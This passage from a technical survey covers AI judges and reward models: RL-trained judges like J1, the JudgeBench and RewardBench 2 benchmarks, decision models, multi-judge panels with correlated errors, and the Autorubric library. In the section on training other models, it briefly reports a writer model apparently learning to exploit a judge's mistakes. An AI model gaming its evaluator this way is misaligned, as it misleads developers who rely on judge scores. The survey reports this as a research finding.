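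Reinforcement learning can produce a much more accurate judge than copying another model's reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4B model to predict which of two stories a larger judge preferred. Before training, it was right 60.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning (a method called STaR) raised this to 60.7%, and training it to copy a 32B model's reasoning raised it to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%.

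J1, from Meta, is a good example of the full procedure. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two versions, starting from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

1. They collected 22,000 prompts, of which 17,000 came from real chatbot conversations and 5,000 from a set of mathematics problems. Each prompt had a good and a bad answer. For the chat prompts, the bad answer responded to an altered instruction. For the mathematics problems, it reached the wrong result.
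2. They put each pair into the same training batch in both orders, so that always choosing the first answer would earn a reward only half the time.
3. For each pair and order, the judge wrote five separate judgments.
4. Each judgment earned a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct and 0 if it wasn't.
5. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then adjusted the model, making judgments more probable if they had earned more than the average of their group of five, and less probable if they had earned less.

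In its standard form, GRPO measures how much better or worse a judgment did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for judgment i. If three of the five judgments are correct, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so A_i is +0.82 for each correct judgment and −1.22 for each wrong one. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The training pairs therefore have to be ones that the judge sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

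A small penalty kept the 8B version close to its starting point, but the researchers dropped the penalty for the 70B version to encourage exploration. The judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether each answer was correct.

The table compares J1 with other models on two benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
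|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, not trained to judge | 85.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 86.9% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 93.8% | 56.6% |
| J1 70B | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 90.6% | 68.9% |

EvalPlanner used the same training pairs as J1, so comparing the two shows what reinforcement learning added to DPO. J1 was ahead by only 12 of 350 pairs on JudgeBench, which could be chance. But it also did better on 12,700 pairs with known correct answers, by 72.9% to 70.2%, so it probably has a small real advantage. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model that reasons at length, was still better at judging difficult answers.

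These results came from the simple reward for a correct verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the 8B judge only if it was right with the two answers in both orders. On the same 12,700 pairs, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. Such a reward needs careful design, because the training algorithm can cancel it. Raychev and colleagues gave every correct judgment in a group a bonus if most verdicts were right in both orders. This doubled all the rewards in the group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the bonus.

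J1 also has a pointwise version, trained without any scores from people. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and earns a reward in training if the better answer gets the higher score. On the 12,700 pairs, the 8B pointwise version was right 53.8% of the time and tied on 9.4%. The pairwise version was right 58.4% of the time in a single order, but only 43.9% of the time when it had to be right in both orders.

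Other developers were working on similar judges at the same time. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on 1.27 million judging examples, then with reinforcement learning on 237,000 more. On a benchmark that combines the 12,700 pairs with human votes, its 27B version scored 62.2%, against 69.6% for J1 70B. But Llama 3.3 70B, which was not trained to judge, scored 65.8%, so size may explain much of the gap. *RightDiff* (2026) describes two variants of RM-R1, another judge of this type. One starts from an ordinary Qwen 2.5 model and the other from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs.

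### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

RewardBench 2 is one of two benchmarks widely used to compare judges. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished prompts from real users. In most domains the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | How the benchmark decides which answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two models independently agree on which answers contain errors |
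| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies rubrics, then people check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Questions with several right answers, written for the benchmark |

The Ties domain includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones.

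Some of these choices may favour particular judges. The factuality labels come from two models, so factuality scores partly measure agreement with those models. The wrong answers in the Focus domain resemble the self-generated pairs that some judges train on. Skywork's 8B model scored 98.4% in that domain, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in mathematics Gemini led by 89.8% to 77.6%.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones when both look plausible. Tan and colleagues took difficult general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, so a judge can't use differences in style between models to identify the right one.

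The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit for picking the right answer twice, or for picking it once and declaring a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues give the chance score as 50%, but a judge that guesses independently each time would pick the right answer twice only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first answer would score zero.

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench |
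|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | Trained to judge | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM 33B | Trained to judge | 35.7% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | Trained to judge | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | General | 56.6% |
| Skywork Critic 70B | Trained to judge | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | General | 80.9% |

These results from 2024 and early 2025 look bad for the first dedicated judges, but those judges started from weak models, so it is fairer to compare each one with the model it was trained from. Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the original Llama model. Training helped, but reasoning models that had not been specially trained to judge did much better.

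One reason is that judging these pairs takes much the same ability as answering the questions. GPT-4o answered 54.6% of the questions correctly and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two scores differed more in some subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it (75.0% against 58.9%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% against 73.8%).

### The strongest judges of 2026

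Skywork-Reward-V2 was still ahead in an October 2026 comparison. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that its 8B version scored 87.6% on RewardBench 2 and 76.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.2% and 61.5% for the general model Qwen3 32B. The JudgeBench test apparently showed each pair of answers in only one order, because always picking the first answer scored 50%. Qwen's score would therefore probably be lower under JudgeBench's original rules, which test each pair in both orders. The order makes no difference to a reward model like Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores each answer separately.

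*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an even higher JudgeBench score, 88.3%, for a 26B judge trained with GRPO to reason about two answers, score them and rank them. The developers tested it on a smaller subset of JudgeBench, so the figure isn't comparable with the others. When they limited its output to 4,096 tokens, the score fell to 83.7% because some judgments ran out of space before reaching a verdict. They hadn't checked the judge against human preferences in Indian languages.

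*JudgePanel* (2026) compared specialised judges with general models on four benchmarks and found no consistent advantage for the specialised judges. Most of them also had a position bias.

The comparisons also leave out the best general models. *RightDiff*, from November 2026, still uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as its general models. Trained judges have clearly beaten general models from 2024 and some newer mid-sized ones, but these results don't show how trained judges compare with the frontier models of late 2026. Because the best general models are missing, scores below 90% are also weak evidence that RewardBench 2 is still hard, although Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database entry covering 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

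### Using a trained judge to train other models

Many dedicated judges are built to train other models, and accuracy on a benchmark is an imperfect guide to how well they do that. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. But when they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, those with scores from about 50% to 68% produced similarly good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. They therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

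Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap in creative writing. Their judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than those that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and writer were both 4B models, the writer's rating peaked at 961 Elo with the verdict-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. With the reasoning judge, the rating then fell to 501 as training continued, possibly because the writer had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

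That result is tentative because the two types of judge also differed in training method, and the ratings came from a 32B verdict-only judge, which may have favoured writers trained by judges of its own type. A smaller test with another model as the rater was inconclusive.

Training a model against a judge can also damage abilities that the judge doesn't protect. After the Indian developers trained their model against their 26B judge, only 24.5% of its translations into English were in the right script, down from 98.6%. The model often copied the original text instead of translating it.

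### Decision models

A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether such models could replace language models in scoring answers against rubrics. They compared two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's open-weight Decider) with three cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five received the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, drawn from nine human-labeled test sets covering chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogue.

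The decision models were far cheaper. Judging everything cost $0.063 with Jev and slightly less with Decider.

| Judge | Cost relative to Jev | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1× | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29× | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66× | 105 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325× | 16 minutes |

The study compared each decision model with three language models on nine test sets, for 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. In eight more, the difference was reliably within 5 percentage points. The remaining 11 were inconclusive, so the study doesn't show that Jev is equally good everywhere. Decider was ahead in eight comparisons and behind in five, but three of its leads were on HelpSteer2, whose labels were part of Decider's training data.

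Cheap judges of this type vary in accuracy. CLM, another decision model, scored 47.5% on JudgeBench in the October comparison, below the 50% expected from chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch expected a judge that doesn't write out its reasoning to make different mistakes from one that does. They tested this on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven test sets that used graded scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors, but the study didn't include the companies' best models.

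Some of these "errors" may be debatable labels. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention. For example, 36.3% of their scores on learner essays were 4s or 5s, while Jev and the three language models almost never scored these essays that high. Decider came closer to the raters on these essays, and Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why.

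Shared errors limit the benefit of combining the two types of judge. In a cascade, the decision model judges every case and passes the ones it is unsure about to a language model. This can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model keeps and correctly judges some cases that the language model would get wrong. There were few such cases with Jev. With the cheap language models as backup, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen to work best on the test data. On most test sets, though, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

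### Do trained judges generalise?

Critics argue that a trained judge learns the patterns of its training data and does badly on anything new. In the RAND study, Prometheus had over three times GPT-4.1's error when judging responses to harmful requests. This result fits the objection, but the two models also differed greatly in general ability.

Singh and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They trained judges from three base models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on pairs of right and wrong answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers.

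At least part of that drop came from old training data. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because strong models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, but judges trained on the strong models' answers did better at judging them. The gain was up to 7.6 points with DPO and small with supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. Their better results on familiar questions may simply reflect remembered answers rather than good judgment.

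The study also suggests a remedy, which is to train judges on new answers. Judges trained this way lost little accuracy on old answers, and sometimes improved. For two of the three base models, continuing to train an old judge worked nearly as well as training a new one from the base model. But each retraining changes the judge, so evaluators have to rescore old answers to compare them with new ones.

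Better consistency is another argument for trained judges, although a consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, training reduced one measure of inconsistency from 0.530 to 0.245 for M-Prometheus 3B, a small multilingual judge.

Singh and colleagues didn't test judges trained with reinforcement learning. J1's results suggest that such judges' skills do transfer to some extent. J1 was trained on chat prompts and mathematics problems. Compared with the Llama model it started from, J1 70B improved most on mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%. But it also improved on code, from 59.6% to 66.0%, and on graduate-level science questions, from 61.2% to 65.9%.

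## Panels of several judges

An evaluator who doesn't know which judge to trust can use several and combine their verdicts, for example by majority vote. Such a group is called a panel, a jury or an ensemble. It helps only if its members make different mistakes. A panel of three small models may cost less to run than one large model.

### The case for a panel

The mathematical argument for panels comes from a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters make their mistakes independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90.1% of the time. When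 the probability is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single judge. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35.2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such results as the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, applied the idea to model judges. Their panel, PoLL (Panel of LLM Evaluators), had three fairly small models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge, on six datasets.

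Most of the datasets contained factual questions. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marked the model's answer correct or incorrect. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. On Arena-Hard prompts, the judges compared answers with a baseline, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table shows Cohen's kappa with human verdicts on three sets of questions, and Kendall's tau with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes.

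| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost one-seventh to one-eighth as much. Its errors were also spread more evenly across the models it graded, partly because no single developer's model decided the result, which limits self-preference.

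GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its background knowledge instead of just checking the answer against the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, which is about GPT-3.5's level and still below the panel's. On the factual questions, the panel beat its best member by much less than it beat GPT-4, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

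### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges' mistakes are independent enough for Condorcet's argument to apply. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. It judged 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened between two events. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label was used as the gold label.

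For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI the average over all pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

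Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is divided by k when the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, part of the variance remains however many judges there are. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 reduce the variance about as much as 2.18 independent judges would. At the same correlation, five judges give 1.95 effective votes, and an unlimited number would give only 1/0.391, or 2.56 effective votes.

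Kohli also estimated how accurate the nine judges would be if their errors were independent. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and measured how often each judge confused one label with another in each group. A simulation then drew each judge's vote separately at those rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time. The table compares this simulated panel with the real one, and includes a repetition of the analysis on 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench.

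| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Real panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Gap between the two panels | 22.0 points | 14.0 points | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |

The panel tied with its best member on MNLI and did worse than that member on every other dataset. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy the most, by 1.3 points.

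Some of these shared errors are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. But on 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the gold label, so the judges were disagreeing with a narrow plurality. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

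Human judges aren't completely independent either. When Kohli drew ten human labels per item from the pool, they amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. By that comparison, a model panel provides roughly half as much independent information as a human one.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The correlation on MNLI averaged about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. Changing the prompt's wording or label order made almost no difference, and asking for reasoning first raised the correlation to 0.456.

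Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found this pattern outside judging. They examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch compared decision models with language models and found that judges that work differently can share errors too.

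Newer models have not changed the result. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same three inference datasets and found that the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also tested how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of human opinion, for example a 60/30/10 split among the three labels. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

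### The typical judge and the best judge

Verga and colleagues' results, which favour panels, are compatible with Kohli's, which seem to count against them. Kohli's panel did badly only in comparison with the best judge. It too beat a typical member, scoring 72.0% on MNLI against an average of 67.5% for the nine judges.

Kohli reconciles the studies by saying PoLL's advantage was over the average judge. This is mostly right, but Verga and colleagues also reported each member's results, and the panel beat all three members in three of the four columns above. One likely reason is that its members were about equally good, so there was no outstanding judge for the others to outvote. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood out, scoring 84.2% on its own, and the other eight judges lowered the panel's score to 77.7%.

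An evaluator can't know which judge is best without labels, and reputation is an unreliable guide. In the PoLL study, GPT-4 had the lowest kappa of the four judges on Natural Questions, though it would have been the natural choice. The best judge also changes with the task. In Kohli's study, it was Qwen3 32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest judges of whether it was complete. A panel protects against choosing a poor judge, but it is somewhat less accurate than a well-chosen single judge.

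Other comparisons between a panel and its best member have mixed results. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight judges scored 47.87% and 50.43% in two conditions, against 48.14% and 50.32% for the best single judge in each. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that pooling three weak judges of debate speeches improved their result by 5 points, while pooling strong ones had no effect. The most favourable result comes from a study of German law exams cited in *GPBam* (2026), in which three pooled models agreed with expert marks better than the best of the three did, by up to 0.15 on a version of kappa for ordered grades. That gain depended on giving the judges the full grading context.

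Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured average bias in panels of up to five judges. Adding the second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third added little. Kohli's formula gives the same pattern. At a correlation of 0.391, the second judge adds 0.44 effective votes, the third adds 0.25 and the ninth adds 0.04.

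### Repeating or replacing a judge

A cheaper kind of panel collects several votes from one model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by sampling each judge repeatedly, with some randomness, on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3.

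The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. With five votes, it judged about eight more pairs correctly than with one. This model was a poor candidate for voting because it was wrong more often than right. If its votes had been independent, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority of five would have been right only 43% of the time. Panels that mixed different models did worse than they would have if their votes had been independent.

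Repeated votes from one model reduce random variation between runs, and averaging them gives finer scores, as in G-Eval, which takes 20 samples. But they can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a judge with a newer or larger model. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two series, Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and MiniMax from M2 to M2.7, using three datasets of answer pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only two comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next. On PandaLM's test set, the 32B model was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B model (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge was best on all the datasets. If a score changes when the judge is replaced, the change is therefore weak evidence that the new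 score is more accurate.

They also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. Weak judges improved greatly when paired with strong ones. Qwen3 4B reached 89.7% on LLMBar when paired with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The simplest explanation is that the weaker judge adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Some of the improvement may also be an artefact, because the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened.

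### Rules for combining verdicts

Majority vote is suited to combining the judges' labels, and the mean or median to combining their scores. *GPBam* takes the median of three judges so that one unusually harsh or lenient judge has little influence. More elaborate rules are meant to give better judges more weight.

The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates judges' reliability without gold labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates from them how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, uses those estimates to revise the labels, and repeats until the results settle. When judges make the same mistakes, the method can take their agreement as evidence that they are right. In Kohli's tests it scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the majority vote's 72.0%, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly above the majority vote. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which does require gold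 labels, reached 72.2% on MNLI. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, report better results from modelling the causes of shared errors. If many judges favour long answers, their scores rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to quality. CARE tries to separate this influence from quality using only the judges' scores. The researchers tested two versions with 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. One version beat majority vote on all six datasets of labels and preferences, by 3 to 21 points. The other beat majority vote on some of the six but was 8 points worse on one. The headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error relative to majority vote, comes from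 a single dataset. Plain averaging also did much better than majority vote on that dataset, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than averaging's.

Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit as the others, but didn't test CARE. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared CARE with other ways of combining judges, so it is unclear whether it would beat the best single judge. By default, CARE also assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If the judges all respond more strongly to length than to quality, CARE needs some human ratings to separate the two.

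Changing the voting threshold can help when all the judges err in the same direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes out of 14 were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

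The researchers estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. With the lower threshold, the estimate was off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The panel wrongly accepted about 5% of all items and wrongly rejected about 4%, and because these errors nearly cancel, the estimate is more accurate than the individual verdicts. The threshold of four came from human-labelled data, and a different task would probably need a different one. Missing verdicts can also distort the estimate, since majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points before the researchers repaired badly formatted outputs.

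Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' pairwise probabilities gives the same result as averaging their probabilities before fitting it, so an erratic judge counts as much as a reliable one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability term for each judge and estimates it together with the ranking.

Evaluators can also choose the panel's members more carefully. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, although the new members ranked 11th or lower in individual accuracy. They helped because their errors overlapped less with those of the remaining judges. The researchers chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

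### Disagreement as a warning sign

A panel's disagreements show which verdicts most need checking. Kohli's MNLI results, grouped by the number of judges who chose the winning label, show how accuracy falls as the vote becomes closer:

| Votes for the winning label | Items | Panel correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 319 | 91% |
| 8 | 178 | 79% |
| 7 | 159 | 65% |
| 6 or fewer | 344 | 54% |

If people checked only the items with seven votes or fewer, they would review half of the data and find about three quarters of the panel's 280 errors. Checking a random half would find only about half of them. The panel's disagreement correlated only weakly with human disagreement (Spearman correlation of 0.30), so a split vote doesn't necessarily mean that people would disagree about the item.

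Unanimous verdicts can be wrong too. The panel was wrong on 29 (9.1%) of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests judgments of how plausible statements are, all 11 judge configurations gave the wrong verdict on 5 of 30 items in one category. No voting rule can correct such errors, and only having people check some unanimous items would reveal them.

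## Evaluation libraries and what they implement

If each model call covers one criterion, three judges applying a ten-criterion rubric need 30 calls per answer, and code must then read the verdicts and combine them. Evaluation libraries provide that code. Hosted evaluators provide it as a service, sometimes with the provider's own judge model.

### What a library adds to a judge prompt

An evaluation library fills a prompt template with the question, the answer and the criterion, then searches the judge's reply for the verdict. Many libraries also retry failed requests, log every verdict with its explanation, and cache replies to avoid sending identical requests again. Libraries then combine the verdicts into scores, and a few compare those scores with human labels.

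How a tool handles unreadable verdicts can change a result. *Model Grading* documents the judges in Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If Inspect can't find a grade in the judge's reply, it doesn't query the judge again and leaves the answer out of the average. OpenAI's score graders instead turn any reply that isn't a number into a 0, according to OpenAI's *Graders*.

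Suppose a judge accepts 70 of 100 answers, rejects 20 and gives unreadable replies for 10. Inspect's rule excludes the unreadable replies and gives a score of 70/90, or 78%, while OpenAI's includes them in the total and gives 70%. Inspect's rule is fairer if the unreadable replies are random. But a judge may produce them more often for certain answers, such as very long ones, and excluding them then biases the score. Researchers should therefore report how many replies were unreadable.

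### How Autorubric works

Rao and Callison-Burch wrote Autorubric because methods such as judge panels and abstention were scattered across papers, and researchers kept rebuilding them. The library scores one answer at a time and doesn't do pairwise comparison. Each judge checks each criterion in a separate call and has to give a short explanation that cites the answer. For a negative criterion, the judge is instructed to count a fault only if the answer commits it, not if the answer warns against it.

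Some criteria have several options, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Judges can favour an option because of its place in the list, so Autorubric shuffles the options for each answer. Each option keeps the same numerical value wherever it appears. The shuffling uses a recorded seed, so a rerun has the same order.

If a judge abstains on a criterion, Autorubric leaves that criterion out of the answer's score by default, but the user can choose to count it as a failure or give it partial credit.

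Users who have human-graded answers can add some of them to the prompt as examples, a technique called few-shot calibration. Autorubric picks examples with a balanced mix of verdicts, because a judge shown mostly "met" verdicts might become biased toward giving that verdict. It can also compare the judge's verdicts with the human ones and report accuracy, Cohen's kappa and rank correlations, with confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates each figure on many random resamples of the data.

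By default, Autorubric uses one judge and no graded examples. If the user adds more judges, it takes the majority vote on binary criteria and the mean on ordinal ones.

The configuration below grades answers to a real exam question about why removing a fifth electron from silicon takes much more energy than removing the fourth. It covers three of the points the human graders looked for.

```python
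from autorubric import Criterion, FewShotConfig, LLMConfig
from autorubric.graders import CriterionGrader

criteria = [
    Criterion(weight=1.0, requirement=
        "Says the 3rd and 4th electrons feel the same core charge"),
    Criterion(weight=1.0, requirement=
        "Says the 5th electron feels a higher core charge"),
    Criterion(
        weight=2.0,
        requirement="How well does the answer explain the link "
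                    "between potential and ionization energy?",
        scale_type="ordinal",
        options=[
            {"label": "Not explained", "value": 0.0},
            {"label": "Partly explained", "value": 0.5},
            {"label": "Fully explained", "value": 1.0},
        ],
    ),
]

grader = CriterionGrader(
    llm_config=LLMConfig(model="gemini/gemini-3-flash-preview"),
    training_data=graded_answers,
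    few_shot_config=FewShotConfig(n_examples=5, balance_verdicts=True),
)
```

Here `graded_answers` holds student answers with human verdicts on the same three criteria. Grading each new answer takes three calls. An answer that makes the first point, misses the second and partly explains the third scores (1 + 0 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.5.

### Chemistry grading

The silicon question comes from RiceChem, a dataset of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, with human verdicts on 27 binary criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 819 of these verdicts. It matched the human grader on 78.0% without examples and on 80.7% with five examples per criterion. Adding the examples corrected 54 of the model's verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. The researchers don't claim the gain is statistically significant, because verdicts on the same student's answer aren't independent.

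In an earlier study, a much smaller model, RoBERTa, had reached 86.8% accuracy after training on most of the dataset. On a question left out of its training, its accuracy was 61–69%. A general model with a rubric is therefore probably better for a new exam question, and a trained model for a question that many students will answer.

In a separate run with five examples, Gemini got 156 of the 819 verdicts wrong. Two criteria, both about whether the answer "partially explains" something, accounted for 44 of those errors. On one of them, Gemini was right for only 5 of 32 students.

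Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the general difficulty of grading partial credit, but the separate calls may also contribute. The rubric pairs each partial-credit criterion with another for a full explanation. The human graders seem to have awarded one or the other, since the top score on each question equals the total of all the weights except the one for partial credit. A judge that is given only the "partial" criterion lacks this information, and may reasonably mark a full explanation as meeting it too. The configuration above avoids the problem by combining the two criteria into one with three levels, although nobody has tested whether this improves accuracy.

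### ResearcherBench

Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to compare three AI research systems on ResearcherBench. The table also includes the scores that the benchmark's creators reported with an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judge | Gemini Deep Research | OpenAI Deep Research | Grok 3 DeepSearch | p-value for the gap between the top two |
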